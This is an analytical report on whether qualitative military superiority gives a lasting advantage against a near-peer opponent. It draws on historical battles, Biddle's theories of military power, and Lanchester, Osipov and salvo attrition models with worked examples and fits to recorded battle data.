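# Does Qualitative Military Superiority Give a Lasting Advantage Against a Near-Peer?

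## The question and the terms it depends on

Qualitative superiority in war is an advantage per unit of force, so the better force would win if numbers were equal. The advantage may come from better weapons, skill, organisation or judgment. Its counterpart is mass, the quantity of troops, weapons and munitions that a side can field and replace. In the 1980s NATO planned to defeat the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, while outnumbered. *Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling, 2026), a study for RUSI, a British defence institute, recounts how NATO's members came to presume a technological lead over any enemy after the Soviet Union collapsed. Tollast and Watling think Britain can no longer presume one.

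The dispute is over whether qualitative superiority defeats an opponent of comparable strength quickly and for good, or whether the opponent copies, counters or outlasts the advantage. Germany's two invasions of France support opposite answers. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, but the invasion it began in 1914 failed after four years of fighting. The comparison is imperfect because Germany was also fighting Russia in 1914 but not in 1940. Still, nobody would have predicted such different outcomes from the two countries' size and wealth alone.

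### Where quality comes from

Weapons are the obvious source of qualitative superiority, such as a gun that outranges the enemy's or an aircraft that enemy radar can hardly see. Skill and organisation are harder to measure, because they show up only in what an army does with its weapons. The Dupuy Institute, an American group that studies combat through historical data, uses a rough formula that divides the combat power ratio implied by a battle's result by the ratio that theory predicts for the forces present. For Antietam, a battle of the American Civil War, this gives 1.16 / 0.71 = 1.63. The side predicted to be almost a third weaker performed as if it were slightly stronger, and 1.63 is its relative combat effectiveness. That number also includes the effects of luck and anything else the prediction left out, so it is a loose measure of skill.

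Strategic judgment is skill in choosing whether, where, when and for what aim to fight, and how to divide resources. It can fail even when engineers and soldiers do excellent work. Germany's V-2 ballistic missile was a remarkable machine, but an essay on quality and quantity from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, describes it as a blunder because the programme used as much labour and precision machining as several armoured divisions would have needed and did not change the outcome of the war.

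Judgment should be considered separately, partly because commanders' work has become harder. *Military Developments of World War I*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, compares war before 1914 to ordinary chess, and war since then to chess on several levels where each player moves ten or twenty pieces at once. Commanders had more to coordinate and less time to decide.

### What makes an opponent a near-peer

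American officials use "near-peer" mainly for China and Russia, as in Senate testimony that the Department of Defense reported. The term is loose and a little political. A *Washington Examiner* opinion piece, "It's time to retire the term 'near-peer' competitor", objects that it implies a rival who has similar capabilities but is never quite an equal. In this report, a near-peer is an opponent with comparable resources that can absorb early losses, replace them and adapt, because whether an advantage lasts depends on what the opponent can do after a bad start.

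That definition becomes circular if applied after the outcome is known. If a state collapses in six weeks, one can say that it could not absorb its losses and so was never a near-peer. By that reasoning, no near-peer ever loses quickly. It is better to judge a state by the population, industry, armed forces, allies and room to retreat it had when the war began. By that test, France was a near-peer of Germany in 1940, and its fall counts as evidence.

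By the same test, Iraq was not a near-peer of the United States in 1991. In her introduction to the roundtable *The Pursuit of Military Superiority* (Karlin, MacDonald and colleagues, 2018), the strategist Mara Karlin described the war as a quick fight with extremely limited aims against a third-rate power. The American force that won had been preparing to fight the Soviet army.

Near-peer status also changes over time. *The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman and colleagues, 2001), a RAND study, uses "proto-peer" for a state that is not yet a peer but could become one. A long war gives the weaker side time to grow into a peer, provided it survives the opening. *The Operational Environment*, an American military outlook for 2021–30, forecasts that technology on the two sides of a near-peer conflict will be roughly equivalent, and that the advantage will go to whoever has the best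 people and the best approach. If that is right, one side could still gain a lead through skill and judgment.

### Battles, campaigns and wars

At Isandlwana in 1879, about 15,000 Zulu troops with spears defeated more than 1,800 British troops with rifles and artillery, but the Zulu kingdom lost the campaign. Germany won the campaign of 1940 and lost the war in 1945. Much of the disagreement about military quality comes from people using evidence from one level, whether battle, campaign or war, to draw conclusions about another.

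The U.S. Army's main operations manual, *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), opens its first chapter with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's definition of war as "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will". On that view, a decisive victory is a military result that ends the enemy's ability or will to continue the war. Destroying an army achieves this only if the enemy cannot raise another or decides not to.

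A side can have a good exchange ratio, meaning enemy losses divided by its own, and still lose. Suppose that one side has 100 tanks and destroys four for each one it loses, while the enemy can field 500 over the whole war, including replacements. When the better side has lost its last tank, the enemy still has 100. To outlast the enemy, the better side would have needed an exchange ratio above five. The outcome of attrition, the wearing down of an enemy through cumulative losses, depends on whether a side's exchange ratio exceeds the ratio of the enemy's total forces to its own over the whole war.

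The 1943 tank battle at Kursk roughly followed this pattern. According to the Hoover Institution essay, Germany lost 1,612 armoured vehicles and the Soviet Union more than 6,000, a ratio of a little under four to one in Germany's favour. The essay also puts Soviet losses at five times Germany's, which doesn't match its own figures. Soviet factories, with help from Allied convoys, replaced the Soviet losses, and Germany did not regain the initiative in the east.

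Vietnam shows the role of will more clearly. Tollast and Watling report that 1,419 US Marines and about 7,500 North Vietnamese had died by the time the Marines left their positions along the demilitarised zone in 1969, an exchange ratio of just over five to one. During the 77-day siege of the Khe Sanh base in 1968, American aircraft dropped 98,721 tons of bombs on an enemy that had no air power there. The Americans held the base but later withdrew from it, and a North Vietnamese division that had fought in the siege was back in action in the area in 1970. North Vietnam was not a near-peer of the United States in resources, but it replaced its losses, adapted, and kept fighting long enough to win.

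The ratio depends on which losses are counted. Tollast and Watling put Allied tank losses in Operation Goodwood, a British-led attack in Normandy in 1944, at about four times the German losses, using an upper estimate of some 400 Allied tanks. If only tanks beyond repair are counted, the Allied figure may be nearer 140, about twice the German loss. The attack fell short of its aims, but the Allies still won the Normandy campaign.

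### Three explanations of military success

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, sorted theories of why armies win into three groups: numbers, technology and force employment, which is the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) briefly describes the scheme and who holds each view.

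Those who explain victory by numbers count troops, population, economic output or military spending. This school includes the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, and many of the measures international relations scholars use to rank states. The Hoover Institution essay states the view plainly, arguing that in wars of endurance, if both sides have equal political will, mass will smother a better but smaller force. That claim depends heavily on the condition of equal will and on what counts as mass. In the essay's first example, Agincourt in 1415, the English archers were fewer than the French men-at-arms, but they had arrows in quantity.

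Technological explanations of how wars turn out come in two forms. Systemic theories, which political scientists have used widely, hold that the weapons of an age favour attack or defence for everybody. Machine guns helped the defender in the late nineteenth century, for example, and tanks later shifted the balance back towards the attacker. These theories don't give either side an advantage, though they may explain why two good armies reach a stalemate. Dyadic theories compare the two opponents' weapons and give the advantage to the side with the more sophisticated ones. They underlie much of the mathematical modelling of combat. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, recounts how they strongly influenced American policy around 2000, when the Pentagon's plans for "transformation" relied on information networks to link widely spread forces. If dyadic theories are right,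 the better-armed side should beat a near-peer for as long as its lead lasts.

Staff officers and military historians deal with force employment every day, but international relations theorists largely ignore it, and combat modellers tend to hold it constant or leave it out because they think nobody can measure it. Biddle puts it at the centre of his analysis. His "modern system" is the use of cover, dispersal, suppressive fire and small-unit movement to survive modern firepower. Armies that master it lose far less to superior weapons, while those that don't become more vulnerable with each generation of weapons. If two near-peers have both mastered it, new technology should change the result between them much less than it would against an opponent that hasn't.

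Biddle complains that every view in the field is plausible but none is proven. The Dupuy Institute agrees that nobody has found empirical support for the three-to-one rule or for Lanchester theory, the best-known mathematical model of attrition. Biddle also concedes that predictions based on force employment have a poor record. These views are therefore hypotheses, and the evidence to test them has to come from elsewhere.

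### Kinds of technological advantage

"Better weapons" is too broad a term. Tollast and Watling draw distinctions within it that matter for how long a lead can last. They warn that they worked from a limited sample of historical cases, so their scheme is more useful as vocabulary than as a finding.

A technology may let an army do the same task better than its enemy, or do something the enemy cannot do at all. The German MG42 machine gun did the same job as the British Bren. Allied soldiers overwhelmingly testified that the MG42 was superior, while a later technical comparison found it only marginally better because its gunners had to keep changing barrels. Tollast and Watling side with the soldiers because in practice it was better at pinning men down. In 1991, by contrast, satellites let American forces see beyond the horizon, which Iraq had no means of doing. An army facing a better machine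 gun can build a similar one or add more of its own, but an army facing satellites it cannot match needs a countermeasure, such as camouflage or decoys, that reduces the value of the enemy's advantage without equalling it.

The effect of a quality gap also depends on its size, but not proportionally. Tollast and Watling judge that an American-built F-16V with suitable missiles should beat a Russian Su-35S in a direct fight, yet a force of Su-35S fighters with good pilots and a good plan could still stop the F-16Vs from carrying out their mission. The Su-35S would struggle even to detect the F-22, a stealth fighter, and a less skilled American pilot in an F-22 would probably beat a more skilled Russian one. A gap this large, which the weaker side's skill and tactics cannot make up for, is called overmatch. Tollast and Watling present these comparisons as expert judgment and give no combat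 data. In his foreword to the U.S. Army's manual, General James McConville names overmatch and "decision dominance" as goals. Overmatch ought to be rare against a near-peer, since an opponent with comparable resources can usually spend enough to reduce the gap to an ordinary disadvantage.

Finally, a better platform (a single tank, ship or aircraft) is different from a better system, meaning a set of weapons, sensors and communications that work together. In 1940 much French equipment, including tank armour, equalled or surpassed the German, but German radios let tanks, aircraft and artillery act together faster than the French could respond. A system is presumably also harder to copy than a platform, since the copier has to learn to use the equipment together as well as acquire it.

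### What would count as evidence

A quick victory does not show that an advantage is lasting, because an advantage that wins a war in six weeks only has to last six weeks. To attribute such a victory to quality, one must show that the loser was a near-peer in pre-war resources, and that surprise, a blunder or superior numbers at the decisive point do not explain the outcome equally well.

A lasting advantage has to pass a stricter test. The opponent must know about the advantage, have the time and means to respond, and actually respond. The advantage has lasted if the opponent then still loses more than it can replace, or keeps giving ground. Cases where the opponent never got the chance to adapt, or was too poor to, don't show whether the advantage would have lasted.

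When an advantage is instead absorbed into parity, the exchange ratio drifts back towards even, both armies end up with similar weapons, the front stops moving while costs climb, and each improvement helps less than the one before. In the Battle of the Atlantic in the Second World War, German submarines kept improving, but so did Allied codebreaking, radar, sonar, escort ships and longer-range aircraft, and the German advantage shrank. Counting inventions would have been a misleading way to measure that advantage.

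Most real cases probably lie in between. Tollast and Watling expect an advantage to lose value as the enemy learns what it can do, then settle at some level above zero. The useful measurement is therefore how much of the lead remains after a given time. Evan Montgomery, a defence analyst writing in the roundtable by Karlin and colleagues, reached a similar position by asking against whom, in what and for how long the United States could be superior. He concluded that superiority would usually be limited to certain places, periods and types of operation, and that commanders should exploit it before it expires.

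Artificial intelligence matters to this question because it might improve decisions about where to fight and what to build, as well as the weapons themselves. Montgomery argued in 2018 that leads in fields like this could be brief, because civilian firms develop much of the technology and rivals can obtain it from them legally or illegally.

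## What attrition models predict about quality and numbers

Whether a lead lasts long enough to win a war depends partly on how fast the better side destroys the enemy while it has the lead. Attrition equations connect that rate to the outcome. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his in 1914 to show why commanders should concentrate their forces, and M. Osipov, a Russian, arrived at similar equations in 1915 from the results of past battles. The equations have a poor record against real battles, but they are worth working through because many arguments about quality and mass depend on one of them, often without anyone noticing which.

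### The square law

Call the two sides A and B, and let the same letters stand for the number of units each side has left. One A unit destroys enemy units at a rate of *a* per day, and one B unit at a rate of *b*. If *a* is 0.04, then 100 A units destroy four enemy units a day. When every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

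To see who wins, multiply the first equation by aA and the second by bB. Both right-hand sides become −abAB, so aA·dA/dt and bB·dB/dt are equal at every moment. Those are half the rates at which aA² and bB² change. The two quantities therefore fall in step, and the difference between them never changes:

aA² − bB² = constant

If the constant is positive, B runs out of units first, and if it is negative, A does. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that if it is zero, both sides dwindle towards nothing and neither wins. Fighting strength is therefore quality times the square of numbers, which is why people call this the square law. A side with half as many units needs four times the quality to draw level. Numbers count for so much because an extra unit adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target to spread its fire over, while a better gun only adds fire.

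*Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson 1989), a monograph by a US Army major, lists the strict conditions under which the law applies. All forces are within range of one another, both sides commit everything at the start, kill rates stay constant, and fire falls evenly across the enemy. Each shooter also knows where the enemy is and switches targets immediately after a kill, which Johnson equates with perfect command and control. He thought desert training battles between tanks could come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

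According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army publication, concentrating forces helps only until there is no room for another unit to move and fire. It also traces the three-to-one rule for attackers to Lanchester's equations. The square law gives that ratio only if the defender's position makes each defending unit nine times as effective as an attacking unit, which is not a safe general assumption.

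### The linear law

Artillery firing into a wood where infantry may be hiding will hit more men if there are more men in the wood. Losses then depend on a side's own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

Here *a* and *b* are rates per shooter and per target. Multiply the first equation by *a* and the second by *b*, and the right-hand sides match again, so that

aA − bB = constant

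Under the linear law, fighting strength is quality times numbers, not quality times numbers squared. B loses a/b units for each unit A loses, throughout the fighting. Assuming a fixed exchange ratio means using this law. For example, 100 tanks that each destroy four enemies still can't outlast 500.

Lanchester had hand-to-hand fighting in mind for the linear law, where only the men at the front can strike and the rest wait behind them. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) uses one linear law for ancient combat and another for modern indirect fire, and reserves the square law for direct fire. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes the ancient version as a series of one-on-one duels. In such fighting, the larger side's extra men contribute nothing until someone in front of them falls.

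Spreading out helps protect a force from area fire, which is not aimed at individual targets. In *Lanchester combat models*, an introduction to the mathematics, the strength of a force firing blind is inversely proportional to the area over which its enemy has dispersed. The paper recommends using aimed fire from well-dispersed, disguised positions, so that the enemy has to fire without aiming. If the enemy later learns to aim, it may be able to divide the dispersed force, which will then need to regroup quickly.

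So the two sides can fight under different laws. Suppose 1,000 concealed units can aim at an enemy who cannot see them, and the enemy's blind fire is initially a tenth as deadly per shooter as theirs. The quantity aA − bB²/2 then stays constant through the battle, where A and B are the numbers of concealed and exposed units, a is the kill rate of each concealed shooter, and b is the kill rate of each exposed shooter per concealed target. The exposed side needs about 4,470 units to fight to a draw. If both sides could aim, with the same tenfold difference in kill rates, it would need about 3,160. It needs more when firing blind because blind fire gets less efficient as its targets thin out. An advantage in seeing the enemy can therefore be worth more than the same advantage in firepower, as long as the enemy doesn't learn to see equally well.

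### Concentration and judgment

The two laws also differ in how much a good commander can add. Lanchester's own example was Trafalgar in 1805, where Nelson had 27 ships against a French and Spanish fleet of 33 (Airminded, *The air strategist as business guru*, 2006). If the ships are equally good and both fleets fight in full, the square law predicts that the 33 win with about 19 left, because the square root of 33² − 27² is about 19. With the same ships, if Nelson attacks 20 of the enemy while the other 13 are too far away to help, his 27 beat the 20 with about 18 left, then beat the 13 with about 13 left.

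Under the linear law this manoeuvre achieves nothing, because the larger fleet finishes with six ships whatever order the parts meet in. Choosing where to concentrate is a valuable form of strategic judgment when the square law holds and several units can attack the same target. Where fighting is more like a series of duels or an exchange of shells, judgment has to help in some other way, such as choosing which battles are worth the losses.

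Airminded describes a small version of the same tactic, in which one pilot flies ahead as bait and draws off four or five enemy pilots, whom the remaining nine then outnumber. The post concedes that the enemy might not fall for it, which is a serious problem against a near-peer, whose commanders presumably also know the tactic from Trafalgar.

### Three hundred aircraft against 950

In January 2026 Zachary Burdette and six co-authors at RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which includes quantity against quality as one of the four. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the analysis as pitting 300 superb fighters, able to destroy nine enemies for each fighter lost, against 950 cheaper drones. According to ScienceBlog, the drones win "every time".

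The arithmetic is right if the square law holds. With a/b at 9, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The square root of the difference, 92,500, is about 304, which is the number of drones that survive. Under the linear law, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300 = 2,700 and the drones' is 950. Dividing the difference, 1,750, by 9 gives about 194 surviving fighters, and no drones survive.

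Osipov's rule for large battles falls between the linear and square laws. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, explain that he thought a side's casualties also depended on the square root of its own numbers, which lowers the exponent on numbers from 2 to 3/2.

| Law | Quality edge at which 300 equal 950 | Winner if the edge is 9 to 1 | Survivors | Drones lost per fighter lost |
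|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.2 to 1 | Fighters | 194 | 9.0 |
| Osipov's 3/2 | 5.6 to 1 | Fighters | 156 | 6.6 |
| Square | 10.0 to 1 | Drones | 304 | 2.2 |

The drones win only if the power is above about 1.9, so this is a poor example of mass beating quality "every time". Even under the law most favourable to mass, the fighters would win if their advantage were slightly over ten instead of nine.

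The drones also have to arrive together. If they come in waves of 300, 300 and 350, and the 300 fighters meet each wave in turn, the fighters win under the square law with about 237 left. A defender with good radar would try to split the drones up this way by hitting airfields and attacking groups in transit. Records of air combat have generally not fit the square law, which suggests that large air forces often fail to get all their aircraft into the fight at once.

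The RAND report's historical case is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, against the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft, in 1945. ScienceBlog says the jet was roughly nine times as lethal and reports RAND's calculation that three times as many Mustangs would have offset this, three being the square root of nine. It also reports that RAND's analysts think nine to one is probably about as good as any side can get against a sophisticated peer. If that's true, no fighter force could safely meet more than three times its own number in an open aimed-fire battle.

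That ceiling depends on whether the nine-to-one figure is an exchange ratio from battle or a one-against-one comparison of the aircraft. Under the square law, the exchange ratio in a battle is the quality ratio times the ratio of numbers, (a/b) × (A/B), so it matches the quality ratio only when the two sides have equal numbers. If German jets scored nine to one while outnumbered three to one by Mustangs, the quality ratio was 27 to 1, and the Americans would have needed about 5.2 times the numbers to match them. If the figure is a one-against-one comparison, the calculation stands. Combat records from 1945 often make it hard to isolate aircraft quality, because the Allies heavily outnumbered the jets and often caught them landing.

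*Geek of the week*, a post about Lanchester on the Australian policy site The Strategist, discusses an earlier RAND analysis of an air war with China. That analysis gave the American side a much larger quality advantage, 27 to 1, and Chinese numbers still offset it. According to the post, China only has to get close enough in quality for its numbers to make up the remaining gap, either by improving its aircraft or by building more, depending on which is cheaper. The post ranks numbers, persistence and technical quality in roughly that order of importance.

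The strongest support for mass comes from price. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a Chinese J-20, a crewed stealth fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. The same money would buy 4.7 times as many robots. Under the square law, each robot could be 22 times worse than the crewed aircraft and the two forces would still break even, but under the linear law it could be only 4.7 times worse. Chinese military writers are using the same reasoning. Army War College's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* reports an article of 17 March 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, that used the square law to argue that swarms of cheap drones could win through numbers. The article added that this depends on cost control, mass production and logistics that keep units supplied with drones. It also depends on the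 swarm's ability to aim and converge, which is harder to buy cheaply than airframes.

### A lead that expires

So far the better side has kept its advantage until the last shot. Now let the advantage lapse, as it may when the enemy copies or counters it. Take 1,000 units on each side under the square law, with kill rates of 0.04 a day for A and 0.01 for B. If the lead holds, A destroys B in about 27 days and has 866 units left. (Real armies nearly always retreat or surrender well before the last unit, so the days here are useful for comparing cases and not as forecasts.)

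Suppose instead that B finds a countermeasure on day 10, and A's kill rate drops to 0.01. By then A has 919 units and B has 617. The two sides are now equal in quality, but A still wins because it has more units, and it ends with about 681. The fight takes another 81 days, so the whole battle lasts three months instead of one.

B might also reach parity by copying A's weapon, which would raise B's kill rate to 0.04. A again wins with 681 left, this time after another 20 days. The number of survivors is the same because the kill rates affect who wins and by how much only through their ratio. If both sides had equal but more lethal weapons, the war would be shorter.

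Against 2,000 enemy units, the same fourfold advantage only makes A's 1,000 units an even match, since 4 × 1,000² equals 2,000². Each side loses about 2% of its remaining units a day, so B continues to outnumber A two to one. On day 10, A has 819 units and B has 1,637. If A's quality advantage ends that day, A loses its last units about 55 days later, while B still has 1,418.

Once quality is equal, the side with more units wins, so A has to become the larger side before its quality lead ends. Against 1,500 enemy units, this takes about 21 days. A loses if its lead ends on day 10, when it has 869 units against 1,127, but wins if the lead ends on day 22.

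Tollast and Watling expect a partial lead to survive, and even that makes a large difference here. If A's kill rate falls on day 10 from four times B's to twice B's, A's 869 still beat B's 1,127 and finish with about 346. A force that starts at a moderate numerical disadvantage therefore doesn't need a permanent lead, and might do well enough with one that halves. Near a two-to-one disadvantage, though, the lead has to be slightly better than fourfold and last for the whole fight.

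All these results assume that forces can concentrate and aim their fire. If the linear law held instead, a side with a fourfold quality lead would comfortably beat 2,000 enemies, losing one unit for every four it destroyed, and even a short-lived lead would save more units than the side gave up to get it. A lead that lapses is most dangerous for the smaller side when numbers matter most.

### Replacements and stalemate

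Near-peers replace what they lose. Suppose A receives *p* new units a day and B receives *q*:

dA/dt = p − bB and dB/dt = q − aA

Each side holds steady when its losses match its replacements, which happens when B = p/b and A = q/a. With the same kill rates (a = 0.04 and b = 0.01) and daily replacements of 10 units for A (p) and 40 for B (q), both sides hold steady at 1,000 units. A loses 10 units a day and B loses 40, so in the model the fighting could continue indefinitely without either side changing size.

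Even the smallest disturbance would upset the balance. If B receives 45 replacements a day instead of 40, A is gone in about 144 days. If B receives 35, B is gone in about 105. A side that falls slightly short of the balance shoots less, so the enemy loses less and shoots more, and the shortfall grows. The same happens between nearly equal forces with equal weapons. If both sides have kill rates of 0.01 and receive ten replacements a day, a side with 1,010 units eventually destroys a side with 1,000, though this takes about 530 days. Unless the two sides start exactly in balance, one always wins. Losing a lead in quality tips the balance much faster. If A's kill rate falls to B's while B still receives 40 replacements a day and A receives ten, A lasts about 80 days.

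A lead in quality helps less in a long war of production than its size suggests. When A receives ten units a day, its fourfold lead in quality holds off an enemy who receives 40, mostly because of the 1,000 good units A already has. When A receives 100 a day, that starting force is small relative to the reinforcements, and B needs only slightly more than 220 a day to win. As the flows grow, the required ratio approaches two to one, because the square law applies to production as well as to armies and the square root of four is two. A fourfold lead in quality is then worth about a twofold lead in output.

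A stalemate can correct itself only if losses grow with a side's own exposed numbers. Pincombe and colleagues describe a general form, introduced by the analyst Jerome Bracken in 1995, in which losses depend on the number of shooters raised to one power and the number of targets raised to another. With replacements added, the balance is stable when the exponent for targets is larger than the exponent for shooters. Under the square law the exponents are zero for targets and one for shooters, so the balance is unstable. Osipov's exponent of one half for targets is also too small for stability. Under the linear law both exponents are one, exactly on the border between stable and unstable. The side whose replacements times quality are larger then gains slowly and steadily, without the runaway of the square law, and the two sides do not return to a balance.

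The simplest stable case is the log law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers (dA/dt = −cA) and not on how many enemies it faces. This can happen if the enemy has a fixed supply of shells, however many soldiers he has, and the shells land on an area, so that a fuller trench means more casualties. Pincombe and colleagues found something like this independence at Kursk, where the tonnage of German small-arms ammunition fired each day didn't vary with the number of German soldiers. Johnson reports another explanation from Herbert Weiss, who studied the American Civil War. Weiss argued that a force becomes an easier target as it grows, while the firepower it gains from growing tapers off.

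Suppose each side receives ten replacements a day and loses 1% of its exposed troops to shelling each day. Both forces settle at 1,000. If one side sends in 500 extra men, half the excess is gone after 69 days and nearly all of it within a year. If one side instead doubles its effective shellfire, the other loses 2% a day and shrinks to 500, where its daily losses again equal its ten replacements. Long-run losses depend only on replacements, so better guns leave the enemy with fewer troops but improve the exchange ratio only temporarily.

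The area-fire equations with replacements fit trench war best. Gunners on the Western Front fired most of their shells at areas rather than at men they could see, both armies had deep reserves, and both sides learned to hold the front trench lightly to expose fewer men. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* instead applies the aimed-fire equations to Verdun and the Somme, the great battles of 1916. Those equations partly fit the hours of an assault, when machine-gunners could see their targets, but the mixed law in *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*, with area fire by the attacker and aimed fire by the defender, probably describes those hours better. For the war as a whole, the aimed-fire equations with replacements predict that one side would have gained the upper hand fairly quickly, but the front hardly moved for more than three years.

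Even the log law does not describe how such a stalemate ends. A line of 500 may be too thin to hold its trenches, but the equation has no term for a breakthrough.

### Salvoes and the first strike

Lanchester's equations describe a steady exchange of fire in which a small edge takes time to add up. Modern warships fight with a few volleys of missiles, any of which might settle the battle. In 1995 Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, published a model for this. For a single salvo:

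ships disabled = (missiles fired − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

The model calculates the missiles fired by multiplying the number of attacking ships by the accurate missiles each launches, and the missiles intercepted by multiplying the number of target ships by the missiles each can stop. It works salvo by salvo rather than continuously, as *Lanchester combat models* recommends for battles between small numbers of units.

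In a missile exchange between two identical fleets of three ships, suppose each ship fires four accurate missiles, can stop two, and is disabled by two hits. If one fleet fires first, it sends 12 missiles. The target stops six, and the other six disable all three of its ships before they can fire, so the attacker loses nothing. If both fleets launch before either salvo arrives, all six ships are disabled. Because the ships are equal in quality, only the timing of the salvos determines whether one side wins outright or both lose their fleets.

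The outcome depends on who finds the enemy first, and how accurately. Hughes's fuller version of the model multiplies the number of missiles fired by a scouting factor. If the attacker has located the enemy so poorly that half of its twelve missiles go astray, the defenders stop the other six and no ship is hit. Better armament doesn't help a fleet that is found first, either. If the ships sunk in the first example had carried six missiles each to the attackers' four, they would have sunk with the extra missiles unfired.

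A larger fleet can lose if it strikes second. Suppose three ships fight four identical ones, and each ship fires four missiles per salvo, can stop two incoming missiles, and is disabled by two hits. If the three fire first, they launch twelve missiles, of which eight are stopped and four disable two ships. The remaining two ships fire eight missiles, of which six are stopped and two disable one ship. Each side now has two ships, and the side that fired first disables both enemy ships with its next salvo. If the four ships fire first instead, they land ten hits, when six would disable all three opposing ships.

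Defence is the only kind of quality that keeps its value when a fleet is surprised. If each ship can intercept three missiles instead of two, the first salvo of 12 gets only three hits and disables one and a half ships, on average. The survivors' six missiles can't get through the attackers' defences, and a second salvo disables the remaining ships. The first striker still wins, but it has to find its target again. If each ship can intercept four missiles, nothing gets through, and the fleets are deadlocked until one runs out of missiles or interceptors. Because one more interception per ship changes the outcome this much, the model can help show which factors matter but is bad at predicting a real battle, where nobody knows the true numbers until the missiles arrive.

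*Missile detection and destruction robot using detection algorithm* (2024) models a similar duel between two aircraft that take turns firing single missiles, and concludes that shooting first matters more than the probability that a missile kills. This holds when missiles are likely to kill. If each missile has an even chance of killing and neither pilot runs out, the pilot who shoots first wins two times in three, and the other would need missiles that never miss to have even odds. If missiles kill only 10% of the time, the second shooter can even the odds by raising his missiles' kill probability to a little over 11%. Shooting first therefore matters more as both sides' missiles become more lethal, which makes detection more important.

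Under the salvo model, a lead in scouting may need to last only the few hours in which the fleets meet, whereas under the square law an outnumbered army needed its advantage for three weeks or more. The value of the victory then depends on whether the loser can replace its ships. Warships take years to build, so a fleet lost in an afternoon may not be replaced before the war ends, though a near-peer with larger shipyards and enough time could build another.

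## What the records of battles and wars show

Whether 300 superb fighters beat 950 cheaper drones depends on which attrition law describes real fighting. Since the 1950s, analysts have tried to find out by fitting the laws to losses recorded in battles. Other researchers have compared hundreds of battles, or whole wars, to see whether the larger, richer or more skilful side usually wins.

### Fitting the laws to daily losses

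Most of the fitting uses Jerome Bracken's general form of Lanchester's equations. If A and B are the numbers on the two sides, then

dA/dt = −b · B^p · A^q and dB/dt = −a · A^p · B^q

The exponent *p* sets how much the number of shooters matters, and *q* how much the number of targets matters. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

aA^n − bB^n = constant, where n = p − q + 1

So *n* measures how much numbers matter relative to quality. To match its enemy, an army outnumbered two to one needs four times the quality if *n* is 2 (the square law), twice the quality if *n* is 1 (the linear law), and only 1.4 times if *n* is 0.5. Under the log law, a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not the enemy's, so *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and *n* = 0, and numbers count for very little.

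An analyst fits the equations by finding the values of a, b, p and q that bring the calculated losses closest to the recorded ones. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a model that does no better than assuming the average loss every day, and negative for a model that does worse.

J. H. Engel ran the first such test in 1954, using the American invasion of the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal 2022) retraces his calculation. Engel had daily American casualties, but for the Japanese he knew only that they started with 21,500 troops and had almost none left at the end. He divided total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American troop strengths, which gave 0.0106 Japanese casualties a day per American. The same method gave 0.0544 American casualties a day per Japanese soldier.

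Each defender was about five times as deadly as each attacker, presumably because the defenders fought from caves and concrete fortifications, with mortars already aimed at the beaches. Under the square law, that advantage offsets being outnumbered by 2.3 to 1. The Americans started with 2.5 times as many men as the defenders and had landed 3.4 times as many by the sixth day.

Engel judged the match by eye. Stymfal refitted the models by computer and got an R² of 0.994 for the square law, 0.941 for the log law and 0.903 for the linear law. These scores overstate how well all three fit, because he compared the models with the number of Americans still in action, a running total that changes so slowly that almost any smoothly falling curve will come close. When he calculated the Japanese kill rate separately for each day, it fluctuated and drifted downwards, though Lanchester assumed that it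 stays constant. The square law still describes Iwo Jima best, but the battle was unusually close to Lanchester's conditions. The garrison could not retreat or receive reinforcements, and the Americans could shell the whole of the small island.

Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950, in which American forces landed behind the North Korean army, neither proved nor disproved the square law. They tried to explain American casualties from manpower alone. The square law did not fit when they treated the campaign as one battle with fixed kill rates. It did fit when they split the campaign into three battles, with new rates every six or seven days, but so did a model of three battles in which casualties stayed constant regardless of the numbers on either side.

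### The Ardennes and Kursk

A detailed daily record of both sides in the German Ardennes offensive of winter 1944–45 became available in 1989. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) summarises two analyses of it. In one, Bracken combined men, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into a single strength figure, using fixed weights. He kept only 10 of the 33 days because the fighting varied so much in intensity. He then tried a grid of values for each exponent in the Lanchester equations, and the linear law fitted best.

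Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and estimated the exponents by regression. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In his model, a side's losses depended on its own size and not on the enemy's. Stymfal gives Fricker's exponents as p = 0 and q = 3, so an army that doubled in size would lose eight times as many men. Taken literally, these exponents make n equal to −2 and imply that armies get weaker as they grow, which can hardly be a general rule.

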